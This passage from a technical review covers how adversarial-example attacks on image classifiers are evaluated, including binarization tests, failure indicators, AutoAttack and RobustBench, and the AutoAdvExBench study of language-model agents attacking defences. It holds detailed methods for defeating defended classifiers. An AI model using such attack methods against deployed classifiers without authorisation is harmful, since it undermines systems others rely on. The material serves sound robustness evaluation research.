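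ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues that nobody had independently re-evaluated, shows why both tests are useful. The original attack targeted only the classifier. It scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a PGD attack that fools the classifier while matching the features of a non-adversarial image. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

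### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test shows that the attack can find adversarial examples in a two-class network with the same features as the original. The original network may still be harder to attack, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was of EMPIR, which combines several networks that compute at different levels of precision. The evaluation used a working attack but gave it the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model had already mislabelled an image, the attack moved the image away from that wrong label and sometimes corrected the mistake. The attack still got a perfect test score because the two-class network used in the test labels every unaltered image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are always the same.

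The other was feature scattering, a form of adversarial training. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the inner points from 999 to 9,999. If every random point had the same chance of success, a chance of about 1 in 290 would produce that rate over 400 tries. The test was too easy to reveal anything about the attack, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass.

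Reducing the problem to two classes also hides the inconsistency of cross-entropy that Tramèr and colleagues described, which arises only when there are several wrong classes. With two classes, if m is the margin loss, then

cross-entropy = log(1 + exp(m))

Cross-entropy always rises with m, so it ranks every pair of images the same way as the margin loss. An attack might therefore pass the test even if its use of cross-entropy makes it fail on the original network.

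A failed test doesn't show how much a defence's accuracy is inflated, if at all. An attack that finds 60% of planted examples hasn't necessarily missed 40% of the real ones. The four stronger attacks that failed had greatly reduced the measured accuracy of the defences they targeted, yet they still missed too many planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues think even better attacks probably exist, and the people who broke mixup inference had said their attack could be improved. But the four attacks may also have failed because the modified networks were harder to attack than the originals.

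All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. An ordinary adversarially trained network with a thorough PGD evaluation would have been a useful control.

The test also needs a suitable last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to an ensemble and to a classifier that compares features with stored class prototypes. They expect it could also be adapted to a nearest-neighbour classifier, but think it may be impossible for some generative classifiers. On their project page, they advise designers to build their own tests around their particular claims.

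### Six indicators of attack failure

A low test score doesn't show what is wrong with an attack. Pintor and colleagues try to find the cause by recording what happens during the search. Each of their indicators corresponds to a known fault and a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | a step with no derivative, or unstable arithmetic | BPDA |
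| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | randomness or a jagged loss surface | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
| Silent success | the search found an adversarial example but returned an image that isn't one | a bug in the attack code | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | more or larger steps |
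| Transfer failure | the image fools the substitute model but not the defended one | the attack ignores part of the defence | include every part in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no budget | the search is stuck in a flat region | a different loss |

The second indicator compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001:

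V = min( average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1 )

If the loss is 2 at the image and differs by 0.5 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.25, which triggers the indicator. On the models Pintor and colleagues tested, V averaged 0.41 for k-Winners-Take-All and 1 for random input transformations, but less than 0.04 for all the others. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated the two groups. Defensive distillation had a V of zero because its loss is flat, so it would look sound by this indicator alone.

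The fourth indicator uses the best loss found up to each step. If B(k) is that value after k of n steps, then

D = |B(n) − B(n − 10)| / (largest B − smallest B)

If the best loss rose from 1 to 5 during the attack, including a rise of 0.2 in the last ten steps, D is 0.2/4 = 0.05, five times the 0.01 threshold. A ten-step attack that makes any improvement has a D of 1, because its last ten steps are the whole attack. The indicator therefore flags every such attack, which is reasonable because ten steps have often been too few.

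Pintor and colleagues recommend running the checks in a fixed order. The tester first checks ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, and repairs any fault before running the full attack. The tester then checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these checks finds a problem, the tester runs it on ten images with no limit on the perturbation size. The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but the last two require designing a new loss or a better substitute model.

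### Accuracy before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
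| Input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

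The two control models, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, triggered none of the indicators.

Pintor and colleagues repaired some of the attacks with very simple changes. For ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, they increased PGD from 10 steps to 100. The attacks on the two detectors, Turning a Weakness into a Strength and deep neural rejection, had used the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradients were so small that the image hardly changed. The attack on JPEG compression needed more work. The defense's designers couldn't compute a gradient through the compression, so they had attacked the network without it, using a method that stops just after the label flips. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA and a PGD attack that kept going until the model was confident in the wrong answer.

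The indicators can also show when a repair is incomplete. On k-Winners-Take-All, the repaired attack still triggered the indicators for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure, which suggested that the remaining 9% robust accuracy was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to below 1% by averaging over ten times as many random perturbations at each step.

The researchers already knew that the original evaluations of six of the seven defences were wrong. The seventh, deep neural rejection, adds a "rejected" class for suspicious images. Nobody had previously found a fault in it, so its result is better evidence that the indicators can find new problems. Pintor and colleagues also tried the indicators outside image classification. A published attack on MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware, triggered three indicators, while attacks on an Android malware detector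 and a speech-command classifier triggered none.

The results for six published robust image classifiers are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues attacked each classifier with two versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a rescaled margin loss. All six showed unconstrained attack failure, one on all ten images and the others on two to five of the ten. Pintor and colleagues call all these evaluations unreliable.

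That conclusion seems too strong. The search certainly failed, because adversarial examples always exist when there is no budget. But a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255, and Pintor and colleagues do not report a stronger attack that lowers the six accuracies. Their rule is also strict, since it flags a model after one failure in ten images. If the unconstrained attack failed on only 10% of images, the rule would still flag the model about 65% of the time.

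### Outcome and path

The binarization test measures whether an attack succeeds, so it works for any kind of attack, including black-box and transfer attacks. The indicators track the steps of a gradient search, which makes them less general but more useful for fixing an attack. The exception is unconstrained attack failure, which relies on a known answer much as a planted example does, but doesn't require the tester to alter the network.

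Each method can catch faults that the other misses. The wrong-label bug in EMPIR passed the binarization test, but it should trigger silent success if the tester checks against the correct labels. This is because the starting image, which counts as part of the path, is already misclassified, while the image that the attack returns is classified correctly.

A search can converge smoothly to the wrong local maximum without triggering any of the six indicators. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, PGD from a negative start ends at δ = −1 and misses the adversarial example at δ = 1. The gradient is never zero on the way, the loss is stable, and the search converges. Without a budget, the same search continues in the same direction and eventually succeeds. A binarization test might detect this failure, because its score depends only on whether the attack finds an adversarial example within the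 budget.

Both methods can miss the inconsistent cross-entropy loss. The two-class network removes the inconsistency, and the indicators may not detect a problem because the search reaches the highest loss. The silent success indicator would trigger only if the search passed through an adversarial example on the way.

The inverted test and the transfer-failure indicator are meant to catch attacks that ignore a detector. Both have to run the detector to do this, so they can also miss such attacks if the tester leaves it out of the system under test.

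### Use in later work

There is only scattered evidence that other researchers use either method. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the indicators to check its PGD attacks and adds AutoAttack for variety. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector, discusses two of the six failures, non-convergence and non-adaptive attacks. It increases PGD from 40 to 100 steps and finds no significant drop in detection. Pintor and colleagues report that AutoAttack now displays warnings about randomness and zero gradients, which cover part of what the first two indicators measure.

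The binarization test has been used in at least one dispute. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that the defence's original evaluation scored just 60% on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues' code repository had 18 stars on GitHub in April 2025, almost three years after its release. CleverHans, one of the attack libraries in which Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success bug, had 5,600 when they counted. Stars are a poor measure of use, but the difference suggests that far more people run attacks than test them this way.

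*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) rates each attack against a pool of attacks run on the same model. It takes the pool's best result for each image, then compares each attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the pool's curve. This method requires planting nothing in the network and covers the adversarial examples that occur there naturally. But the pool's best result is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an attack can get a perfect rating while missing many adversarial examples if the rest of the pool misses them too.

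## Standard attack suites, public rankings and AI agents that write attacks

Most people who train robust models don't design attacks, so they need one that works without expert tuning. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) report in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that its core papers had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023. Croce and Hein had found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a protocol that could be run on each new defence without adjustment.

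### How AutoAttack works

Two of the four attacks use APGD (Auto-PGD), a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. With ordinary PGD, the tester fixes the step size in advance. Large steps can jump over peaks in the loss, and small ones explore little of the allowed region. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which under an L∞ budget can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

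- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 steps, with checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 8/255, the step size is 16/255 for the first 22 steps. If only 15 of those steps raise the loss, APGD halves the step size to 8/255 and returns to the best image so far. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and then narrows to the most promising part.

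Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one. If z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce, then

x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) + 0.75 · (z − x(k)) + 0.25 · (x(k) − x(k−1)) ]

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. Using cross-entropy, it beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask gradients, on which the largest fixed step worked best. But the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

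DLR = (highest wrong logit − z(y)) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator is the margin loss. For the panda image with logits of 5, 3 and 0, DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, and leaves the gradient unchanged. A model therefore can't stall this search just by having very large logits, which is how defensive distillation stalled attacks that used cross-entropy.

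One of AutoAttack's APGD runs uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of DLR and tries nine wrong classes t in turn:

−(z(y) − z(t)) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits)

The denominator has to change because t might be the third-ranked class. If it were, the simpler fraction would always equal −1 on an image that the model still labels correctly, so its gradient would be zero. The targeted form needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on two-class models such as the ballot classifiers.

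FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. If the gap between their logits is 2 and the gradient of that gap has a Euclidean length of 8, the estimated distance to the boundary is 2/8 = 0.25. FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, then makes a new estimate. The scale of the logits cancels out of this calculation too.

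Square Attack needs no gradient. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds, which is the bundling Goodfellow recommended.

### Published models measured again

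Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. The table shows five of them. The L∞ budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Published accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
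| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Restricted features, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

No single attack was the strongest on every model. FAB did not lower the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All model, which was 79.3% without any attack, while Square did better there than the three gradient attacks. Square was also the strongest on MNIST. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four because it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, while the cross-entropy version once fell 89 points behind.

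Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models had lower accuracy than published, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The median fall was about 4 points. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than published, but its designers had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six randomised models, averaging gradients over 20 draws. Accuracy fell in every test, by 6 to 38 points.

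The median supports the earlier estimate that careful PGD overstates the robustness of an adversarially trained network by a few points. One MNIST model kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64% of the images. However, that model had been trained to be easy to certify, and the defences with the largest falls in accuracy have no certificates to compare with. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

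### RobustBench

The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its maintainers run the test themselves. Designers must provide a public paper and the trained model, but they don't have to release the model publicly. The maintainers may temporarily list a model based on its designers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the entry as unverified.

*RobustBench* admits only models that meet three conditions. Their gradients must generally be nonzero, since a tester would otherwise need BPDA or a similar method, which is hard to standardise. They must give the same output for the same image every time, because averaging over a model's randomness isn't always enough to evaluate it, and a model whose label varies between runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy. Finally, they can't run an optimisation loop before answering, as Defense-GAN does, because attacking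 such a model usually requires a loss written for that defence.

The maintainers accept that these rules may bias the ranking. A good randomised defence would be missing from the list, so the top entry is only the best among ordinary deterministic networks. The maintainers prefer reliable figures for fewer defences to unreliable figures for all of them, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard test for the excluded kinds.

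Anyone can submit a stronger result, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. For the leading models of 2021, this was almost the same as the accuracy under AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its designers added another attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which many people have attacked, the accuracies under the two strongest attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

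The k-Winners-Take-All model shows why the column is needed. The maintainers noticed that Square had lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, so they ran Square again with 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Even 7.4% was probably too high, since Tramèr and colleagues had broken this type of defence almost completely. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

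The best entries in 2021 all used adversarial training with improvements such as extra data. By 2024, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack that Boytsov and colleagues found on RobustBench was 71.1%. That model was trained on extra data and classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly. In 2026, Bunzel still called RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark, but pointed out that it omits ordinary models, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

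### A weak ensemble that scores 90.8%

Boytsov and colleagues built defences that appear far more robust under AutoAttack than they are. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an already trained image classifier and trained only the front end, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end still returned almost the same image it received, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The front end had no rounding step or long loop, and it included a skip connection, a direct path that usually helps gradients flow.

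The gradient still became almost useless to an attacker. Boytsov and colleagues used BPDA to get around the front end. They also built ensembles that answer each query with one of three models, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
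| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square. Choosing a model at random from the ensemble stops Square, which keeps a change when the output improves for the attacker, because that improvement may come only from a switch to another model. The random choice does not stop PGD, but combining it with the front end blocks both kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues had described a similar trick that relied on a rounding step, but here an ordinary differentiable network was enough.

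The ensemble in the last row kept 70% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient averaging followed by Square. Boytsov and colleagues' best ensembles scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. These figures matched or exceeded the best on RobustBench, but BPDA reduced the accuracy of all three ensembles to 5% or less.

Boytsov and colleagues got their highest score from classifiers that they had first trained adversarially at a small budget of 2/255. An ensemble of three, each with a front end, kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The researchers then computed adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and tested the complete ensemble on them. Accuracy fell to 18.2%, so AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by at least 72 points. Some of the remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, because these classifiers had some adversarial training.

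Randomness alone doesn't explain the failure, because AutoAttack can deal with a random choice of models when their gradients are sound. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. In one of these, PGD reduced the models' average accuracy to 30% when it attacked them separately, but left the ensemble with 64%. AutoAttack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

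A user could easily miss the problem. When AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it prints a warning and suggests a special version, but that version leaves out Square and uses only gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square back.

RobustBench would not admit the ensemble because it is random, but a single adversarially trained classifier with a front end appears to satisfy all three rules. One such model had 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.2% under the transfer attack. The warning about Square would at least have appeared, since the gradient attacks had left accuracy at 92.4%.

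### Designing against a fixed suite

Designers can run AutoAttack during development as well as on the finished defence. If a designer tries 50 versions of a defence, some may score well because they are robust, and others because AutoAttack happens to fail on them. Publishing the version with the highest score favours both kinds, even if the designer doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

A defence can also change what counts as a wrong answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests defences that pair every real class with a dummy class, so a ten-class model has 20 logits. Training steers attacked images of pandas towards "dummy panda", and the model reports either panda class as "panda".

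Suppose an attacked image has logits of 2 for panda, 6 for dummy panda and 3 for gibbon. A loss that compares panda with the highest other logit is already positive, so the attack appears to be succeeding, but the model still answers "panda" because it counts dummy panda as panda. More steps would only push the image further into the dummy class. Tramèr and colleagues warned about this kind of inconsistent loss.

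DAWA lowers both panda logits at once. Its loss is a weighted sum,

α · CE(panda) + (1 − α) · CE(dummy panda)

where CE is the cross-entropy for that class, computed after dividing the logits by the gap between the top two. The weight α moves smoothly towards 1 when the panda logit is higher and towards 0 when the dummy logit is higher, so the attack concentrates on whichever is keeping the answer correct.

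On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best-scoring of these defences kept 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. DAWA reduced this to 32.0% in 100 steps, and a longer targeted version reduced it to 29.5%. Accuracy for the other two defences fell from 57.2% to 31.3% and from 50.2% to 39.8%. Yu and colleagues describe the defence as exploiting a weakness of standard attacks. It does have that effect, but its designers may not have intended it. They had proposed dummy classes as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

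These dummy-class models are deterministic and differentiable and have no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's three rules would not exclude them. Adding DAWA to the suite would cover these models, but a later defence might redefine its output in another way.

### The same attack in different libraries

A tester who chooses a good attack may still use a poor implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original code. It ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

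Their score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against budget. For each image they take the smallest successful change that any attack found, which gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. If that attack breaks every image by budget ε₀, and the model's accuracy without attack is ρ, then

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area under this attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

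with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so that ρ · ε₀ is 0.09. If the area is 0.045 for the attack and 0.03 for the best curve, optimality is 0.045/0.06, or 75%. An attack that breaks nothing scores 0. The final score is an average over the models. As with the similar rating in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 100% would mean only that no other attack in the pool did better.

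No attack reached 100%. Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the two forms of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's decision to adjust the step size during the search.

Different implementations of APGD gave very different results. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the search from five random points instead of one, which used up its computation allowance before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. The comparison is a little unfair to ART, because extra starts help when computation is unlimited.

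Changing the loss had a similar effect. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, while the copy in the AdvLib library scored 97% with the DLR loss. Two testers could therefore both report using APGD and get very different robust accuracies. A paper needs to name the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack.

Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. These errors are less dangerous than a weak default setting because the tester notices them. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), advises checking an implementation carefully before using it to judge a model.

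### Language models as attackers

A language model might be able to read a paper, notice a dummy class and write a new loss, which AutoAttack can't do. That would weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language-model agents the code of published defences and asking them to produce adversarial examples.

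They started from 612,495 papers on the preprint server arXiv and used two automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence. They then hand-picked 211 varied defences with public code. They could get the defences from only 46 of those papers to run, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Some papers had several defences or implementations, which brought the total to 51. They added 24 defences from a self-study course at Google, whose writers had rewritten known defences to be short and easy to analyse.

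For each defence, the agent receives 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and it can write and run any code it likes. The agent that Carlini and colleagues built works in four stages:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, for example by replacing a step that has no gradient.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
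4. Extend the attack to many steps, as in PGD.

An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

| Language model | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (given as 13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

The paper is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on real defences. The text gives 6 of 51, or about 12%, and a figure caption gives 9. On either count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on the simplified code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than 3.5 on real defences but worse on simplified ones, so a test using only simplified code would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for attacking real defences.

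Many of the failures had little to do with adversarial examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. Half of its 40 failures came before it tried to compute a gradient. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31%.

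The later failures were closer to those of human testers. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. This gradient was nonzero but gave no useful direction. When a defence's obfuscated gradients survived the FGSM check, the agent never found the right fix.

The scoring rule also means that 100% may be an unrealistic target. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.1% of unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack reduces this to 44.0%, which is still just over half the original accuracy, so even the full suite would not count as breaking the network. The benchmark includes a few defences based on adversarial training, so some failed attacks may reflect real robustness.

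The two Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. The results are more useful as a record of where those agents got stuck than as an estimate of what current agents can do. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still cites the results as the measure of the gap between exercises and real code.

A successful attack is equally conclusive whether a person or an agent finds it. Carlini and colleagues' agents attacked each defence for about $0.50 to $4, so even a moderately successful agent could do much of the outside checking that few people do now. But the researchers caution that some of their versions of the defences may be simplified or badly tuned, so breaking one doesn't always refute the original paper.

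An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence that the defence is sound if the agent usually breaks unsound ones. Suppose that half of all new defences are sound and that an agent breaks 20% of the unsound ones. If it fails on a particular defence, the chance that the defence is sound rises from 50% to only 56%. If the agent instead broke 95% of the unsound ones, the chance would rise to 95%. But researchers would have to measure that success rate on defences similar to the new one, and they can't measure it on defences whose flaws are still unknown. The measured rate would also stop applying if designers used the same agent during development and kept changing a defence until the agent failed.

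## Two recent defences followed from claim to re-evaluation

Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with a stronger attack and recorded each model's accuracy before and after. Such counts show how often published figures fall, but not why the designers believed the original figure or whether the new one is correct. The histories of two recent defences show both. In the first, the attackers made a serious mistake of their own, and in the second, researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Two cases can't show how common such errors are. Both defences are also randomised and process the image before classifying it, so we can learn little from them about ordinary adversarially trained networks.

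### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. The idea came from the human eye, which moves constantly and so sees an object at many positions and levels of blur. The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR image, with widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, changes its contrast and colour slightly, and scales it back to 32 pixels. The network receives all four copies at once, as 12 colour channels instead of 3.

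Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attached a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer of the network. They found that an attack on the network's final output hardly affected most of these classifiers. When an altered picture of a dog made the network output "car", most of the classifiers still output "dog". The defence therefore takes a vote among the classifiers' predictions.

If the defence simply averaged the votes, one badly fooled layer could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, combines the logits in three steps:

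1. From each voter's logits, subtract that voter's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any voter gave the class.
3. For each class, take the median score, or the third-highest if the voters are layers of one network.

Here is an invented example with three voters and a picture of a panda.

| Voter | Logits for panda, gibbon | After steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
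| First | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Second | 4, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Third, fooled by the attack | 2, 20 | −18, 0 |
| Combined score | 3.7, 8.7 (average) | 0, −1 (median) |

The average gives "gibbon" and CrossMax gives "panda". To change CrossMax's answer, the attacker has to fool a second voter.

CrossMax also affects the gradient. In the example, gibbon's median comes from the second voter alone, so the slope of the combined score reflects only that voter, and a small change to the image can make another voter the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan count this as a strength, because the voter the attacker has to influence keeps changing. But k-Winners-Take-All also switched abruptly between values, which made its loss surface jagged.

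### The claim and its evidence

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three of these networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that it reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The leading models on RobustBench had 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training with FGSM raised the defence's accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so sampling error alone could move those results by 7 or 8 points either way.

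For these final tests, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which leaves out Square Attack. They had run all four attacks during development.

Their results table also gives a lower CIFAR-100 accuracy of 37.3% after the second of the two attacks, which is 11 points below the headline figure and 5 points below the RobustBench leader. The lower figure probably differs from the headline because AutoAttack counts an image as broken once the model mislabels it, while the headline figure seems to come from showing the attacked images to the model again with fresh noise. If so, the claim to lead the ranking depended on the scoring rule.

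The most persuasive evidence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the network's gradient for 400 steps towards the label "apple". The result looked like an apple to people, and two other classifiers also labelled it as one. The same procedure on an ordinary network produces noise. They proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose adversarial changes make sense to people will also be robust.

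A gradient can be good enough to produce these pictures and still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255 of a photograph. The pictures came from long searches that allowed large changes, up to 128/255 when Fort and Lakshminarayanan turned a photograph of a pear into one of apples. It was still reasonable to find them convincing, because a gradient that can be used to draw an apple clearly carries information about apples, whereas the gradient in earlier broken defences had been zero, random or misleading. But parametric noise injection had also left a partly useful gradient, which was enough to pass several checks for masking.

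### The re-evaluation

Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues examined the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They plotted the loss around test images and found a spiky surface, where gradient steps easily get stuck. The defence's original evaluation had also failed the binarization test, with a score of 60%. Both results suggested that the original attack was too weak, so they built a stronger one.

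In the corrected version of their paper, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, while their best adaptive attacks left 10.9% and 13.6%. These are averages over ten runs on 100 images. Repeated runs reduce the effect of the defence's randomness, but with so few images the figures could still be off by 6 or 7 points. The gaps between AutoAttack and the adaptive attacks, 51 and 34 points, are too large for that error to explain, so AutoAttack had greatly overstated robustness.

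The first version of the paper had wrongly reported accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the mistake. He wrote his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of every change, and could not reproduce the result. He then read the attackers' code.

Their attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each later round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the total permitted change grew by 8/255 every round. Fort measured changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 out of 255 after the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255. A change half that size was already obvious to the eye.

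Any model should fail at 160/255, because a perturbation that large can turn every photograph grey. The near-zero accuracy therefore did not measure robustness at 8/255, and the bug had made the defence look weaker than it was.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. This went much better than the dispute that spring between Carlini, another of the attackers, and the designers of a different defence.

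### Checking the attack's output

A bug that lets an attack exceed its perturbation budget is much easier to expose than one that weakens the attack, because anyone with the altered images can measure the changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them in a separate script.
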